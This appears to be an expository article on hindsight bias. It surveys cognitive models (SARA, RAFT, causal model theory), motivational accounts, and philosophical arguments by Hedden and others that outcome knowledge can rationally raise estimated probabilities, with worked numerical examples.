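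To simplify the Agatha Christie example, suppose the participant answers by averaging three numbers that come to mind. At first she thinks of 40, 50 and 72, so she answers 54. Reading the correct answer, 66, makes numbers close to it easier to recall. When she tries to rebuild her answer, 40 no longer comes to mind but 52 does, and the average of 50, 52 and 72 is 58. Her answer has shifted because she is now drawing on a different sample of her own knowledge, not because she deliberately adjusted it.

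In SARA, this can happen when learning the correct answer strengthens the links to similar information, or later, when the answer guides the search through memory. Pohl and Eisenhauer argued that their model could explain how the bias varies with factors such as delay, prior knowledge and the plausibility of the answer, and that neither anchoring nor immediate absorption could explain all of these effects. Their first simulation did not differ significantly from real data, which is encouraging, though the test may have missed a difference that exists. Heydemann and Pohl report stronger support from a simulation of anchoring in children and adults, which reproduced the difference between the two groups by changing only what they knew.

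### RAFT and updated cues

Hindsight bias also affects choices between two options, where no number can act as an anchor. In *Hindsight bias: a by-product of knowledge updating?* (2000), Hoffrage, Hertwig and Gigerenzer proposed that people rebuild a forgotten choice from the facts behind it, some of which they have updated since learning the outcome. Their model, RAFT ("Reconstruction After Feedback with Take The Best"), uses a decision rule called Take The Best, in which people check cues in order of reliability and decide on the first one that favours an option.

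In *Hindsight bias*, Hertwig, Fanselow and Hoffrage (2003) illustrate the model with a man called Peter, who bet that Al Gore would beat George W. Bush in the 2000 US presidential election. After Bush became president, Peter remembered betting on Bush. The table shows what Peter might have known about four cues, with the one he trusted most at the top.

| Cue | Before the result: Gore / Bush | After the result: Gore / Bush |
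|---|---|---|
| Promises prosperity | unknown / unknown | unknown / unknown |
| Has charisma | no / unknown | no / yes |
| Is a president seeking re-election | no / no | no / no |
| Belongs to the party in power | yes / no | yes / no |

Before the election, Peter can't use the first cue because he doesn't know its value for either man. He thinks Gore lacks charisma but has no view about Bush, so the second cue doesn't help either. Neither man is a sitting president, so that cue doesn't help him choose between them. The last cue favours Gore, so Peter bets on him.

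After the result, Peter can't remember his bet and tries to work it out again. Charismatic candidates tend to win, so it is reasonable to infer from Bush's win that he has charisma, and Peter fills this gap in his knowledge without noticing. When he applies the same rule as before, he now stops at the second cue and picks Bush, so he concludes that he must have bet on Bush. If he had left the gap empty, he would have picked Gore again.

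Under RAFT, people fill only some of these gaps, and the model can't predict which ones. It also allows for random lapses of memory, which can move a recalled choice away from the outcome. In two studies, Hoffrage and colleagues asked people about the cues as well as their choices. After participants learned the correct answers, their knowledge of the cues shifted towards those answers more often than away from them. Without that feedback, it shifted equally often in both directions. The model's predictions from the updated cues matched what people recalled in 83.5% of cases in one study and 69.5% in the other.

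These matches are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers measured the cues after participants had learned the outcome. A participant who already believes she chose Bush may describe the cues in a way that fits that belief. Hoffrage, Hertwig and Gigerenzer's 1999 working paper provides better evidence. In one of its experiments, helping people recall their earlier knowledge reduced the bias, as it should if updated knowledge causes the error. SARA would also predict this, so the result favours both models over one in which people start from the outcome and adjust.

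### Findings that separate the explanations

SARA and RAFT are difficult to test against each other because SARA covers numerical estimates and RAFT mainly covers choices between two options. Neither was designed for estimates of the probability of a single event, such as Nixon meeting Mao. Blank and Nestler, in *Cognitive process models of hindsight bias*, treat both as models in which feedback changes a person's underlying knowledge. The clearer contrast is therefore between that idea and simple anchoring on the outcome.

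In an experiment by Yopchick and Kim (2012), described by Bernstein and colleagues, people read about a fictional battle between the Hutu and the Tutsi. Some also learned who had won, along with one extra fact, and estimated how likely each result would have seemed to someone who didn't know the winner. When the extra fact was irrelevant, such as the Hutu starting the battle by marching west, knowing the winner produced no bias. When it was that the Hutu had better discipline, people who read that the Hutu had won showed the usual hindsight bias, but people who read that the Tutsi had won rated a Tutsi victory as less likely than uninformed readers did.

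Simple anchoring can't explain this reversal, because starting from the outcome should never push an estimate away from it. SARA can, since the fact about discipline would bring to mind other reasons to expect a Hutu victory. However, only the informed readers had seen that fact, and they may have failed to set it aside, whichever side won. The experiment also measured judgments made on behalf of someone else, so it provides little evidence about how people recall their own predictions.

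Another finding fits poorly with both SARA and RAFT, which describe largely automatic changes in memory. Schwarz and Stahlberg (2003) told some participants that their original guesses had been close to the correct answers, and others that they had guessed too high or too low. Those who thought they had been close showed more bias. They seem to have used the correct answer as a reasonable clue to what they had probably said, which fits a deliberate form of anchoring. People can reconstruct an answer in several ways, so the explanations may all be right for different cases. Blank, Musch and Pohl conclude that no single theory accounts for all the findings.

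## Why outcomes come to seem inevitable and foreseeable

No single theory fits all the findings, perhaps partly because researchers have been measuring different things, a possibility Blank, Musch and Pohl raise. A person can misremember her forecast, believe that the outcome had to happen, or believe that she saw it coming. If each of these has its own causes, a theory that explains one need not explain the others.

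### Evidence that the components come apart

Blank, Nestler and colleagues (2008), in *How many hindsight biases are there?*, tested this idea in four studies. Three of them, on political elections, compared memory distortion with foreseeability and found that the two were essentially uncorrelated. If both came from one underlying bias, the people whose memories shifted furthest towards the result should also have claimed most strongly to have seen it coming. The two measures also usually differed in size and sometimes in direction, and other variables affected them differently. The fourth study showed a similar separation between memory distortion and inevitability.

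A correlation near zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because a noisy measure can't correlate strongly with anything. Blank, Musch and Pohl warn that hindsight scores are sometimes unreliable. If only half of the variation in each of two scores reflects real differences between people, a true correlation of 0.4 will show up as about 0.2, which a small study can easily miss. But noise alone can't make two measures of the same thing consistently move in opposite directions.

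Blank and Nestler (2006), in *Perceiving events as both inevitable and unforeseeable in hindsight*, questioned 101 people online about Leipzig's failed bid to host the Olympic Games. People who had supported the bid and committed themselves to it took the failure personally and tended to see it as inevitable but unforeseeable.

In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, Groß and Bayen (2021) asked 46 younger and 45 older adults to imagine themselves in 16 everyday situations, such as a weekly dancing class. Participants first heard each story without its ending and answered questions about it. They then heard it again with a good ending (you manage a spin for the first time) or a bad one (you twist your ankle and annoy your partner). All answers were on a scale from 0 to 100.

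| Component | Before the ending | After the ending | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory distortion | Expectation, from negative to positive | Recall of that expectation | 7.2 points towards the ending |
| Foreseeability | "I know how the situation will turn out" | The same statement in the past tense | Down 12.6 points |
| Inevitability | The outcome "is essentially determined" | The same statement in the past tense | Down 8.5 points |

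Participants misremembered their expectations in the usual direction, yet they rated the endings as less foreseeable and less inevitable than before. Older adults' memories shifted further than younger adults', but the two groups hardly differed in foreseeability or inevitability. Groß and Bayen point out that only the memory question requires people to retrieve an earlier answer, so a general decline in memory would affect only that answer.

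The falls in the other two ratings may not be errors. A participant who feels sure that the class will go well might give 90 to "I know how the situation will turn out". Once she hears about the twisted ankle, her honest answer to "I knew how the situation would turn out" would be close to 0, because she is now rating the ending she heard rather than the one she expected. After a reviewer raised this problem, Groß and Bayen repeated the analysis with only the later ratings and found the same differences between good and bad endings. That supports the comparison between endings, but it doesn't show that the overall falls were a reversed hindsight bias.

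Experiments that change one component of hindsight bias at a time provide better evidence than correlations. *Hindsight ≠ Hindsight* (Nestler, Blank and Egloff, 2010) reports such experiments. As Groß and Bayen describe the results, people saw an outcome as more inevitable when they had a meaningful explanation for it, whereas surprise reduced their impression of having foreseen it. Participants who suffered a fictitious loss on a risky share purchase rated the loss as less foreseeable in hindsight than in foresight. Roese and Vohs conclude from this work that memory distortion comes mostly from retrieval failures and updated knowledge, inevitability from causal explanation, and foreseeability from motives and people's judgments of their own thinking.

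### Separate components or stacked levels

Blank and colleagues describe the components of hindsight bias as separable and partly independent. Roese and Vohs arrange them in levels, with memory distortion at the bottom, inevitability above it and foreseeability at the top. Inevitability includes memory distortion and adds beliefs about causes, while foreseeability includes both and adds beliefs about one's own ability. Higher levels influence lower ones. A voter who believes she knew Obama would win will tend to conclude that, given the state of the economy, he had to win, but she can believe he had to win without thinking she knew he would.

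The two views often predict the same results, but the Leipzig study fits poorly with Roese and Vohs's stack. If the stack is right, whatever makes an outcome seem less foreseeable should also tend to make it seem less inevitable, yet to the disappointed supporters the failure seemed less foreseeable and more inevitable. Roese and Vohs could reply that the supporters had also found an explanation for the failure, which separately made it seem more inevitable. But if the stack allows for such separate effects, it is hard to think of a result that would count against it.

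The lower steps of the stack are doubtful too. Fischhoff's readers had made no earlier prediction about the Gurkha war to misremember, yet the reported ending still seemed more probable to them. And a forecaster who gave the favourite a 70% chance can say she saw the win coming without believing it had to happen. Given the sparse evidence, Roese and Vohs expect later research to define the levels more sharply. Until it does, a measurement of one level is poor evidence about the other two.

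### How an explanation makes an outcome seem inevitable

Suppose a restaurant with high prices and excellent reviews opens on a quiet street, and a neighbour thinks it has an even chance of lasting a year. When it closes after six months, she wonders why and soon thinks of the quiet street. Few people walk past, which could plainly ruin a restaurant, so she stops looking for other causes. She no longer thinks of the reviews, which had been her reason for expecting success, and the closure seems inevitable from the start. If the restaurant had flourished, she would have begun with the reviews and might have seen the quiet street as part of its charm.

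Roughly, causal model theory explains creeping determinism, the sense that an outcome was inevitable, as a product of ordinary causal reasoning. People should therefore feel it when they find a cause that accounts for the outcome, not when they merely learn the outcome. The result for the fictional battle between the Hutu and the Tutsi fits this prediction, because knowing the winner produced no bias when the only extra fact was irrelevant to who would win.

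Roese and Vohs describe two experiments that show how alternatives to a known outcome fade from people's minds. Louie (2005) recorded people's spontaneous thoughts about a company after telling some that its share price had risen and others that it had fallen. Their thoughts disproportionately fitted the result they had been told. Carli (1999) had participants read about a romantic encounter, which in one version ended in rape. A week later, those who had read that ending misremembered earlier details in ways that fitted it, while the others remembered something closer to an ordinary date.

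People also simplify causes more when they look back. Roese and Vohs take this point from the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1993 that people can appreciate how many causes might combine to produce many different futures, but that once one of those futures has happened, they think only about what could have led to it. A farmer planning for next year knows that a dry spring might ruin the harvest, do little damage or be followed by rain in time. If the spring is dry and the harvest is poor, the same farmer sees only that one led to the other. The farmer no longer considers the dry springs that did little harm, although including them would show how well spring weather predicts the crop.

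Nestler, Blank and von Collani (2008), in *Hindsight bias and causal attribution*, distinguish two ways people might settle on a cause. They might rely on covariation, noticing that restaurants on quiet streets close more often than restaurants on busy ones. Or they might look for a mechanism, the chain by which few passers-by lead to few customers and then to unpaid rent. People can easily find a mechanism in a single case, but a single case gives almost no evidence of covariation. Someone who judges by mechanism can therefore feel that an outcome was inevitable after seeing it happen once.

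People usually learn an outcome and its explanation together, so it is hard to tell which of them makes the outcome seem inevitable and foreseeable. Oeberst, von der Beck and Nestler (2014), in *Reading about explanations enhances perceptions of inevitability and foreseeability*, separated the two by using an event that people already knew about. They gave German and Vietnamese participants the Wikipedia article on the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant, either from before the 2011 disaster or from eight weeks after it began. Only the later version discussed what had led to the disaster, and its readers judged the disaster more inevitable and more foreseeable. Cultural background made no significant difference.

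Both groups knew the outcome, so outcome knowledge alone can't explain this result. But the later article differed from the earlier one in more than its causal explanations, and some of its readers may have learned facts about the plant that justified a higher estimate of the danger. The measure of inevitability was also rough. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the internal consistency of its items was 0.60 among the Germans and only 0.31 among the Vietnamese.

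Thinking about how things might have gone differently can strengthen the bias as well as weaken it. The thought "she might have won the match" brings another result to mind, but "if she had trained harder, she would have won" also attributes the defeat to too little training, which can make it seem inevitable. Nestler and von Collani (2008), in *Hindsight Bias and the Activation of Counterfactual Mind-Sets*, had some participants unscramble "if … would have" sentences before reading an unrelated story. In two experiments, these participants found the story's outcome more inevitable than people who read it without doing the exercise. They also saw a particular earlier event in the story as a stronger cause, which statistically accounted for the difference. The analysis can't fully establish which judgment came first, because people who already think an outcome was inevitable may rate its apparent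 cause as stronger as a result.

### Why surprise can raise or reverse the bias

An unexpected outcome gives people more reason to look for causes than an expected one. In Mark Pezzo's 2003 sense-making account, the effect on hindsight bias depends on whether they find any. Roese and Vohs summarise the later evidence similarly, writing that a surprising outcome can increase hindsight bias only if people find a coherent explanation that resolves the surprise.

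A football fan might give the weaker team a 10% chance of winning, and then see it win. If she learns that the favourites' goalkeeper played with a broken finger, the result makes sense, and she may come to think that the weaker team had a 40% chance all along. If she finds no explanation, she remains surprised, and the surprise reminds her that she hadn't expected the win. She might even decide that the team's chance had been only 5%, which would be hindsight bias in reverse.

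David Mazursky and Chezy Ofir reported reversals of this kind in 1990. Melvin Mark and Steven Mellor disputed that report in 1994, and in 1997 Mazursky and Ofir returned to the question of whether surprise strengthens the bias or reverses it. By 2007 the findings were so mixed that Blank, Musch and Pohl called the influence of surprise "quite complex". They cited Müller and Stahlberg, who proposed that surprise has several effects at once and used three experiments to separate them.

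Some of the conflict may come from asking people different questions. Nestler and Egloff concluded in 2009 that whether surprise increases or reverses the bias depends on the component of the bias. Causal model theory suggests why. The fan can believe that the favourites were bound to lose with an injured goalkeeper, and also that she couldn't have known about the injury because the club kept it secret. Her explanation makes the result seem inevitable, but she remembers being surprised and so knows that she didn't foresee it. An experimenter who asked her only about inevitability would record a strong bias, while one who asked her only about foreseeability might record a reversal.

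Surprising outcomes also leave more room for hindsight to raise their estimated probability. An estimate of 10% can rise by 90 percentage points, but an estimate of 90% can rise by only 10. To isolate the effect of explanation, researchers need to compare equally unexpected outcomes, some with an explanation and some without.

### Mistaking ease of explanation for predictability

An explanation's content can affect judgment, and so can the ease with which it comes to mind, which psychologists call fluency. People who find an outcome easy to explain may take that ease as a sign that the outcome was easy to predict.

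Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and their colleagues tested this in a series of experiments that Roese and Vohs describe. They asked participants to list either two or ten reasons for what had happened, or two or ten ways in which things could have turned out differently. Most people can easily think of two reasons but struggle to reach ten. Listing ten reasons made the outcome seem less predictable than listing two did, while listing ten alternatives made it seem more predictable. If only the content of the lists had mattered, both effects should have been reversed. Participants seem to have concluded that if other outcomes were so hard to imagine, the real one must have been foreseeable.

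Sanna and Schwarz (2003) addressed the simpler possibility that a longer list is less convincing because a person's ninth and tenth reasons are probably worse than her first two. They encouraged some participants to blame the difficulty of thinking of reasons on something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room, and the effects disappeared. Blaming the lighting doesn't make a reason any better or worse, so the participants must have been using the difficulty itself as evidence. An outcome can therefore come to seem foreseeable because someone has explained it clearly, whether or not the explanation is right.

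People may also misjudge how easy their own predictions were. In an experiment by Bradfield and Wells (2005), participants watched a video about a couple, learned that one partner had been unfaithful, and guessed which. Those who heard that they had guessed correctly were more likely to say that they had paid close attention, that the video supported their guess and that the judgment had been easy. They later rated themselves as better at understanding other people in general, so a lucky guess could give them the same impression of skill as a good one.

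### The need for control

Motivational accounts add that people often want the past to look a particular way, which the explanations so far don't require. Blank, Musch and Pohl describe these accounts as later additions to the cognitive explanations, which most researchers still regarded as important and perhaps primary.

One proposed motive for hindsight bias is a need to see the world as orderly. People who believe an accident was predictable can hope to predict the next one, which is less frightening than believing accidents happen at random. Roese and Vohs cite several studies in which people with a stronger need for control, or for definite answers, showed more hindsight bias. But people who dislike open questions may also accept the first plausible cause and stop searching. Causal model theory would then predict a stronger bias in them even if seeing the event as predictable gave them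 no comfort.

### Avoiding blame

People also have reason to protect their opinion of themselves. A manager who says that nobody could have foreseen the failure of her project is in effect denying that it was her fault. We would therefore expect less hindsight bias after bad outcomes, at least among the people responsible or directly affected.

In a 1991 study of layoffs at a manufacturing firm, Mark and Mellor found that workers who had lost their jobs showed less hindsight bias than workers who had kept theirs or other members of the community. Self-protection is a natural explanation, but the three groups may also have differed in what they had heard beforehand. Some workers who expected the layoffs may have found other jobs in time, in which case those who were laid off would have been the less suspicious ones.

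Mark, Boburka and colleagues (2003), in *I couldn't have seen it coming*, predicted that people would judge a bad outcome that befell them as less foreseeable than onlookers did. They did not expect the same gap for good outcomes. If the gap arose only because the people affected knew less than the onlookers, it should appear for both kinds of outcome. Roese and Vohs count this work among the studies that found less bias after bad outcomes.

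### Softening disappointment

Other studies have found more bias after bad outcomes. Orit Tykocinski explained this in 2001 as retroactive pessimism, in which disappointed people make a loss hurt less by deciding that they never had much of a chance. In her research, people who had failed to secure an attractive deal came to see the failure as more inevitable. After Benjamin Netanyahu lost the Israeli election of 1999, his disappointed supporters showed more hindsight bias than his opponents.

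Kara-Yakoubian and Spaniol (2024), in *Emotional aftermath of the 2020 U.S. presidential election*, found a similar difference among 272 Americans. Before the vote, participants predicted how many electoral college votes each candidate would win, and about three weeks later they tried to recall their predictions. Republicans showed more bias than Democrats about Joe Biden's total. Each person's score was

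|*J*₁ − *F*| − |*J*₂ − *F*|

where *J*₁ is the original prediction, *J*₂ the recalled one and *F* the actual result. Biden won 306 votes. A Republican who predicted 220 and remembered predicting 250 would score 86 − 56 = 30.

This score can never be larger than the original error. A Democrat who predicted 320 votes for Biden could score at most 14. If supporters of each candidate were optimistic about their own side, the loser's supporters made larger errors and had more room to shift, whether or not they felt disappointed. The same problem arises with the Israeli voters if Netanyahu's supporters had expected him to win. To show that disappointment matters, researchers would have to compare supporters and opponents who made the same prediction.

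### Where the two motives predict opposite changes

A person can want to avoid blame and soften disappointment at the same time. Someone who loses her job may judge the loss less foreseeable, because she can't be blamed for not preparing if she had no warning. She may also judge it more inevitable, because the loss is easier to accept if the company was going to close her department whatever she did.

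Blank and Peters (2010), in *Controllability and hindsight components*, used this idea to explain why some studies find less bias after bad outcomes and others find more. They compared it with a rival explanation, that people deny having foreseen bad outcomes they could have influenced and call other bad outcomes inevitable.

| Explanation | Bad outcome within the person's control | Bad outcome outside the person's control |
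|---|---|---|
| Control | Less foreseeable | More inevitable |
| Components | Less foreseeable, possibly more inevitable | Less foreseeable, possibly more inevitable |

In an experiment with 210 people, Blank and Peters independently varied the degree of control and the component they asked about. The results strongly supported the component-based explanation, although perceived control also had some influence.

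Roese and Vohs give control a different role. They suggest that people who can only watch a bad outcome, such as fans of a losing team, claim to have foreseen it because this makes them look knowledgeable. If so, an uncontrollable defeat should come to seem more foreseeable, whereas under the component explanation it should come to seem only more inevitable. Election studies that rely on recalled predictions can't distinguish these explanations, because "I knew he would lose" and "he never had a chance" could both lead a voter to recall the same figure.

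### What depression adds

If hindsight judgments help people cope, they may work differently in people who are depressed. *Hindsight bias in depression* (Groß, Blank and Bayen, 2017) reports two experiments in which people with varying levels of depressive symptoms imagined everyday situations that ended well or badly. Those with more symptoms judged bad endings, but not good ones, to be more foreseeable and inevitable in hindsight. They also remembered having gloomier expectations of the situations that ended badly.

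In these experiments disappointment accompanied the shift in memory, although if retroactive pessimism is right, seeing a bad outcome as inevitable should console people. Groß, Blank and Bayen suggest that the usual process of regulating feelings has gone wrong. They also propose that depressed people have a negative view of the past, which hindsight bias helps to maintain. This second idea doesn't depend on the first. Someone who expects things to go badly can easily explain a bad outcome and isn't surprised by it, because it fits what she already believes. The easy explanation and the lack of surprise would both make the outcome seem more foreseeable and more inevitable, even if she wasn't trying to manage her feelings.

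### How much a purely cognitive account explains

The same reasoning applies in reverse to people who aren't depressed. Participants in Groß and Bayen's 2021 study, which excluded anyone with moderate or severe depressive symptoms, expected the situations to turn out fairly well, with an average rating of 69 out of 100. Bad endings should therefore have surprised them more, and they rated those endings as less foreseeable than good ones. Groß and Bayen acknowledge that this difference, which looks like self-protection, may only reflect optimism. Perceived inevitability also fell further after bad endings, the opposite of what retroactive pessimism predicts. Groß and Bayen suggest that participants had trouble explaining the bad endings because the stories gave no causes for them.

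Even the Leipzig pattern has a cognitive explanation. Supporters of the bid probably had higher hopes than other people, so its failure surprised them more and seemed less foreseeable. Because they cared about the bid, they probably also thought harder about why it had failed, and a convincing reason would have made the failure seem inevitable. Motives might still matter by prompting the search for causes or making some causes more welcome than others.

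Motivational accounts also imply that hindsight judgments should be related to how people feel. Groß and Bayen found that neither foreseeability nor inevitability was related to the joy, anger or sadness that participants expected to feel. They describe earlier results as mixed and inconclusive. However, most of those studies used imagined events, and people need little consolation for a misfortune they only imagine.

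*The Effects of Disappointment on Hindsight Bias for Real-World Outcomes* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2008) provides better evidence. The researchers asked 153 students how likely each of 30 events was to happen to them in the next two months, and later asked them to recall their estimates. Among events that happened, the bias was smaller for the unpleasant ones. The analysis accounted for how likely the students had thought each event was and how much control they had over it, so optimism is a less convincing explanation than in the studies that did not record expectations. Because the students were recalling their own estimates, the result suggests that self-protection can affect what people remember predicting as well as what they say they could have foreseen.

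## When a higher probability in hindsight is justified

After an event, people sometimes have good reason to conclude that it was more likely than they had thought. Whether they are right depends on whether they are judging how likely such an event now seems, what the evidence at the time supported, or what a particular person predicted. Someone who wrote down a forecast of 30% and remembers it as 60% has made a mistake about the last of these.

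### An urn with unknown contents

Fischhoff and Beyth gave an example in which a higher probability in hindsight is correct. Someone draws balls from an urn that holds red and blue balls in an unknown proportion, putting each one back before the next draw. The first four draws produce two red balls and two blue ones, and the fifth ball is blue. The probability of drawing a blue ball was 50% before the fifth draw and should be above 50% after it.

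How far above depends on what one believed about the urn at the start. If every proportion of blue balls seemed equally likely, the probability that the next ball is blue is

(*b* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

where *b* is the number of blue balls in the *n* draws so far. After four draws this is 3/6, or 50%. After the fifth it is 4/7, or about 57%.

| | Before the fifth draw | After the fifth draw |
|---|---|---|
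| Estimated chance of drawing blue from this urn | 50% | 57% |
| What the first four draws supported | 50% | 50% |
| What the forecaster said | 50% | 50% |

The contents of the urn haven't changed, so it is reasonable to say blue probably had a better than even chance all along. But the forecaster's 50% was still correct given the four draws she had seen. If she now says she should have given 57%, she is counting a ball she hadn't seen when she made the forecast.

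Fischhoff and Beyth were convinced that in real life such increases in probability often just make events look less surprising. To prove this, they would have needed a known model of how the events come about, and few real events have one. Remembered predictions were easier to test because they could check them against the original questionnaire.

### What the Gurkha readers might have learned

Fischhoff made a similar concession about his first experiment. He imagined a judge who already knows of four wars just like the one in the passage, two of which the Gurkhas won. If she learns that they won this one too, she may properly raise her estimate of their chances above 50%. She might also learn how much the heat and cold mattered, or something about colonial warfare that changes how she reads the other facts. Fischhoff accepted that the higher probabilities in his experiment "could conceivably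 reflect what judges learn from outcome reports".

Fischhoff doubted that the higher probability was justified, but at first mainly because historians who had noticed the tendency distrusted it. Nobody can say what the correct probability was for a single war in 1814. He asked readers in his second experiment to ignore the ending, partly to clarify what kind of change he had found. In the introduction to his collected papers, he counts separating the bias from genuine learning as part of his contribution.

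### Hedden's argument

In the urn example, everyone knows what the first four draws were and what they supported. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019) that people judging real events are usually unsure what the earlier evidence was or what it supported, and that the outcome is evidence about both.

People who look back on a decision rarely have all the evidence that was available at the time. A juror in a case about a train derailment may read expert testimony and safety reports, but a long-serving railway employee will have seen things that no briefing can convey. The derailment makes it more likely that those observations pointed towards danger. This inference assumes only that evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it. Hedden notes that it would fail if a demon systematically planted misleading evidence.

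Even a judge with all the evidence may not know what it supports. Hedden imagines someone analysing data on a chemical and a rare cancer who can't remember one step of the formula. She is choosing between two versions, which put the probability of cancer after exposure at 0.999 and 0.001. If she then learns that an exposed person got the cancer, she should be almost certain that the first version is right.

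A less extreme case shows the arithmetic. Suppose a judge thinks that the evidence supported a probability of either 30% or 70%, and that the two are equally likely. Her expected support, the average of the possible levels weighted by how likely she thinks each is, is 50%. In 100 such cases, the event would happen in about 15 of the 50 where the evidence supported 30%, and in 35 of the 50 where it supported 70%. Once it has happened, the chance that the evidence supported 70% is therefore 35 out of 50, or 70%, and her expected support becomes

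0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 58%

The evidence supported whatever it supported before the event. Only her estimate of that level has changed.

Hedden also argues from the fact that if A makes B more likely, then B makes A more likely. Most philosophers accept that you should become more confident of a claim when you learn that your evidence strongly supports it. It follows that when you learn the claim is true, you should become more confident that your evidence strongly supported it. Hedden and Dorst (2021) extend this argument in *(Almost) All Evidence is Higher-Order Evidence*, claiming that almost all evidence is partly evidence about what your evidence supports.

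### Objections to using the outcome

Aaron Bronfman reaches a similar conclusion in an undated paper, *Rationality in Hindsight*, with the example of a fictional basketball player who is expected to stay in Cleveland but moves to Miami. He considers three reasons to think the move can't show whether the prediction was rational: good evidence is sometimes misleading, the outcome wasn't part of the evidence, and it seems unfair to criticise people for not knowing the outcome.

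The 58% calculation already allows for misleading evidence, since it leaves a 30% chance that the evidence supported a probability of only 30% and the event happened anyway. The outcome is also relevant even though it wasn't part of the evidence. In the same way, an answer key helps a marker who can't follow a student's working, even though the working was sound or unsound before anyone saw the key. The objection about fairness is a good reason not to blame a forecaster because of one outcome, but that outcome can still be evidence about her reasoning.

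A more technical objection is that a perfect reasoner would already know what her evidence supported, so the outcome could teach her nothing about it. Hedden replies with an example from the philosopher David Christensen. A perfect reasoner proves a theorem, then learns that someone put a drug in her coffee that causes subtle logical errors in 99% of people. She should doubt her proof even if she is immune and the proof is correct. Hedden admits that this doesn't settle the matter. But even if the objection succeeds, people's failing is that they are unsure what their evidence supports, and responding to the outcome is still a sensible way to deal with that uncertainty.

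### Judging what someone else knew

In *Finding Error* (2003), the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico had already defended a narrower version of Hedden's first point. He argues that a juror can properly use an accident as evidence of what a manufacturer knew, if the manufacturer was in a position to know about the danger and may now be unable or unwilling to reveal everything it knew. The accident makes it more likely that the product was dangerous, and therefore more likely that the manufacturer knew it was. If the juror could find out exactly what the manufacturer had known by other means, the accident would add nothing to that evidence.

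Sanchirico applies this to an experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski about a city that had built a drawbridge. Debris might collect under the bridge in winter and cause a flood. Fewer than a quarter of the participants who judged the risk beforehand put it above 10%. Other participants acted as jurors after a flood and were told to hold the city responsible if the risk had been above 10%. Well over half of them did. Some of the difference may be reasonable, because the city had been operating the bridge for several months and jurors could suppose that it knew more about the danger than their summary of the case included.

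In 1998, Mark Kelman, David Fallas and Hilary Folger distinguished three kinds of hindsight bias. In primary bias, a person gives an event a higher prior probability after learning that it happened. In secondary bias, she believes that she would have given the same figure beforehand, and in tertiary bias, she thinks that others were unreasonable not to give it. In their experiments, people who could easily calculate the prior probability didn't change it after learning the outcome. People did change it when they couldn't calculate it, or when they learned that the outcome had come from a hidden feature of the situation and not from chance alone. Kelman, Fallas and Folger concluded that primary bias may often be rational.

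The primary judgment can be right when the other two are wrong. If a gambler sees a six come up and then learns that the die was weighted towards six, she should conclude that a six had been more likely than one in six. But she would be wrong to think that she would have said so before the roll, or that other gamblers should have known.

### Whether psychologists overlooked the point

The philosopher Mikkel Gerken replies directly to Hedden in *Assessing the Evidence for Outcome Bias and Hindsight Bias* (2024). He restates Hedden's insights as two principles and argues that psychologists often recognise them, use them in their explanations and design experiments around them. He concludes that there is still ample evidence for both biases.

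Fischhoff's concession supports Gerken, as does Baron and Hershey's 1988 paper on outcome bias. In a passage Sanchirico quotes, Baron and Hershey warn that an outcome may properly affect beliefs about what a decision-maker knew. But in several of their experiments, participants received the statistics available to a doctor and could still suppose that the doctor knew more about the particular patient. Sanchirico thinks this may have left room for participants to use the outcome reasonably.

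Many participants also believe using the outcome will help them. Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn describe experiments on this in *Intentionally Biased* (2019). In a task based on Fischhoff's, participants knew the correct answer to a question and estimated how many people would choose it. About 70% thought using the answer would make their estimates more accurate. In another study, participants first said whether they would use the correct answer to predict someone else's response. The researchers then showed the answer to a random subset of them. Only those who had said they would use it showed hindsight bias.

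Dietvorst and Simonsohn conclude that people can generally disregard information they are told to ignore, but don't want to. This would help explain why simple warnings fail, since they give people no reason to think the information is useless. However, people who use the outcome on purpose can still give it too much weight.

### How large a rise is justified

To separate learning from bias, one can ask how unsure the judge was about what the evidence supported. If the possible levels of support are well calibrated, the justified rise in expected support is

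variance / *m*

Here *m* is the expected support before the outcome is known, and the variance is the average squared distance between *m* and the possible levels. In the earlier example, both levels are 0.2 away from an expected support of 0.5, so the variance is 0.04. Dividing that by 0.5 gives a rise of 0.08, or 8 percentage points. If the judge knows exactly what the evidence supported, the variance is zero and no rise is justified.

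The formula suggests that learning could explain quite a lot of the rise in Fischhoff's first experiment, which averaged 10.8 points. For an ending that at first seemed 25% likely, that rise would be justified if the reader's uncertainty had a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 16 points. Someone who has read 150 words about an unfamiliar war might well be that unsure. But the rise for a British victory, from 33.8% to 57.2%, would require a standard deviation of about 28 points. That is nearly as much uncertainty as if every figure from 0 to 100% were equally likely, which seems too much for someone with the passage in front of her.

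The false endings don't rule out this explanation. They misled some groups about the passage, but each reader believed her ending was real and could respond reasonably to it.

A second check, which doesn't require an estimate of anyone's uncertainty, is whether the possible rise and fall in a judge's estimate balance when each is weighted by its probability. If they didn't, she would know before the outcome which way her opinion would move on average. In the 30%-or-70% example, expected support would have fallen from 50% to 42% if the event had not happened. For unlikely events, the fall should be small. If a 10% estimate would rise to 19% when the event happens, it should fall to 9% when it doesn't. A reviewer who judges every warning that came true to be better supported, but doesn't judge the others to be less supported, fails this check.

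Hedden calls his defence of hindsight bias partial. He accepts that people may shift their estimates too far, or for reasons such as protecting their self-esteem, but suggests that hiding outcomes from jurors, or having them think of reasons to expect the opposite, might make their judgments worse. Sanchirico adds that if jurors rationally give outcomes too little weight, an irrational shift in the same direction might partly correct the error. Whether a particular remedy does harm depends on how far jurors shift and how far they should.

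### Recalling one's own prediction

Sanchirico considers it plainly irrational to infer from an outcome what you yourself would have thought without knowing it. Kevin Dorst disagrees, and in *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, an essay written after Joe Biden's poor debate performance in June 2024, he extends Hedden's reasoning to people's own earlier opinions.

Dorst asks readers to guess how likely his brother thinks it is that Dorst likes broccoli. If they learn that Dorst does like it, they should raise their guess, because his brother probably knew. Dorst argues that people should revise their estimates of their own past opinions in the same way if they are unsure exactly what they thought and believe that their opinions tend to match the truth. Someone who said that Biden was 75% likely to be too old to campaign effectively may not be certain that 75% captured her real view. Dorst accepts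 that no shift is justified when people know exactly what they thought, as with a fair coin, or when they have no reason to trust their earlier judgment.

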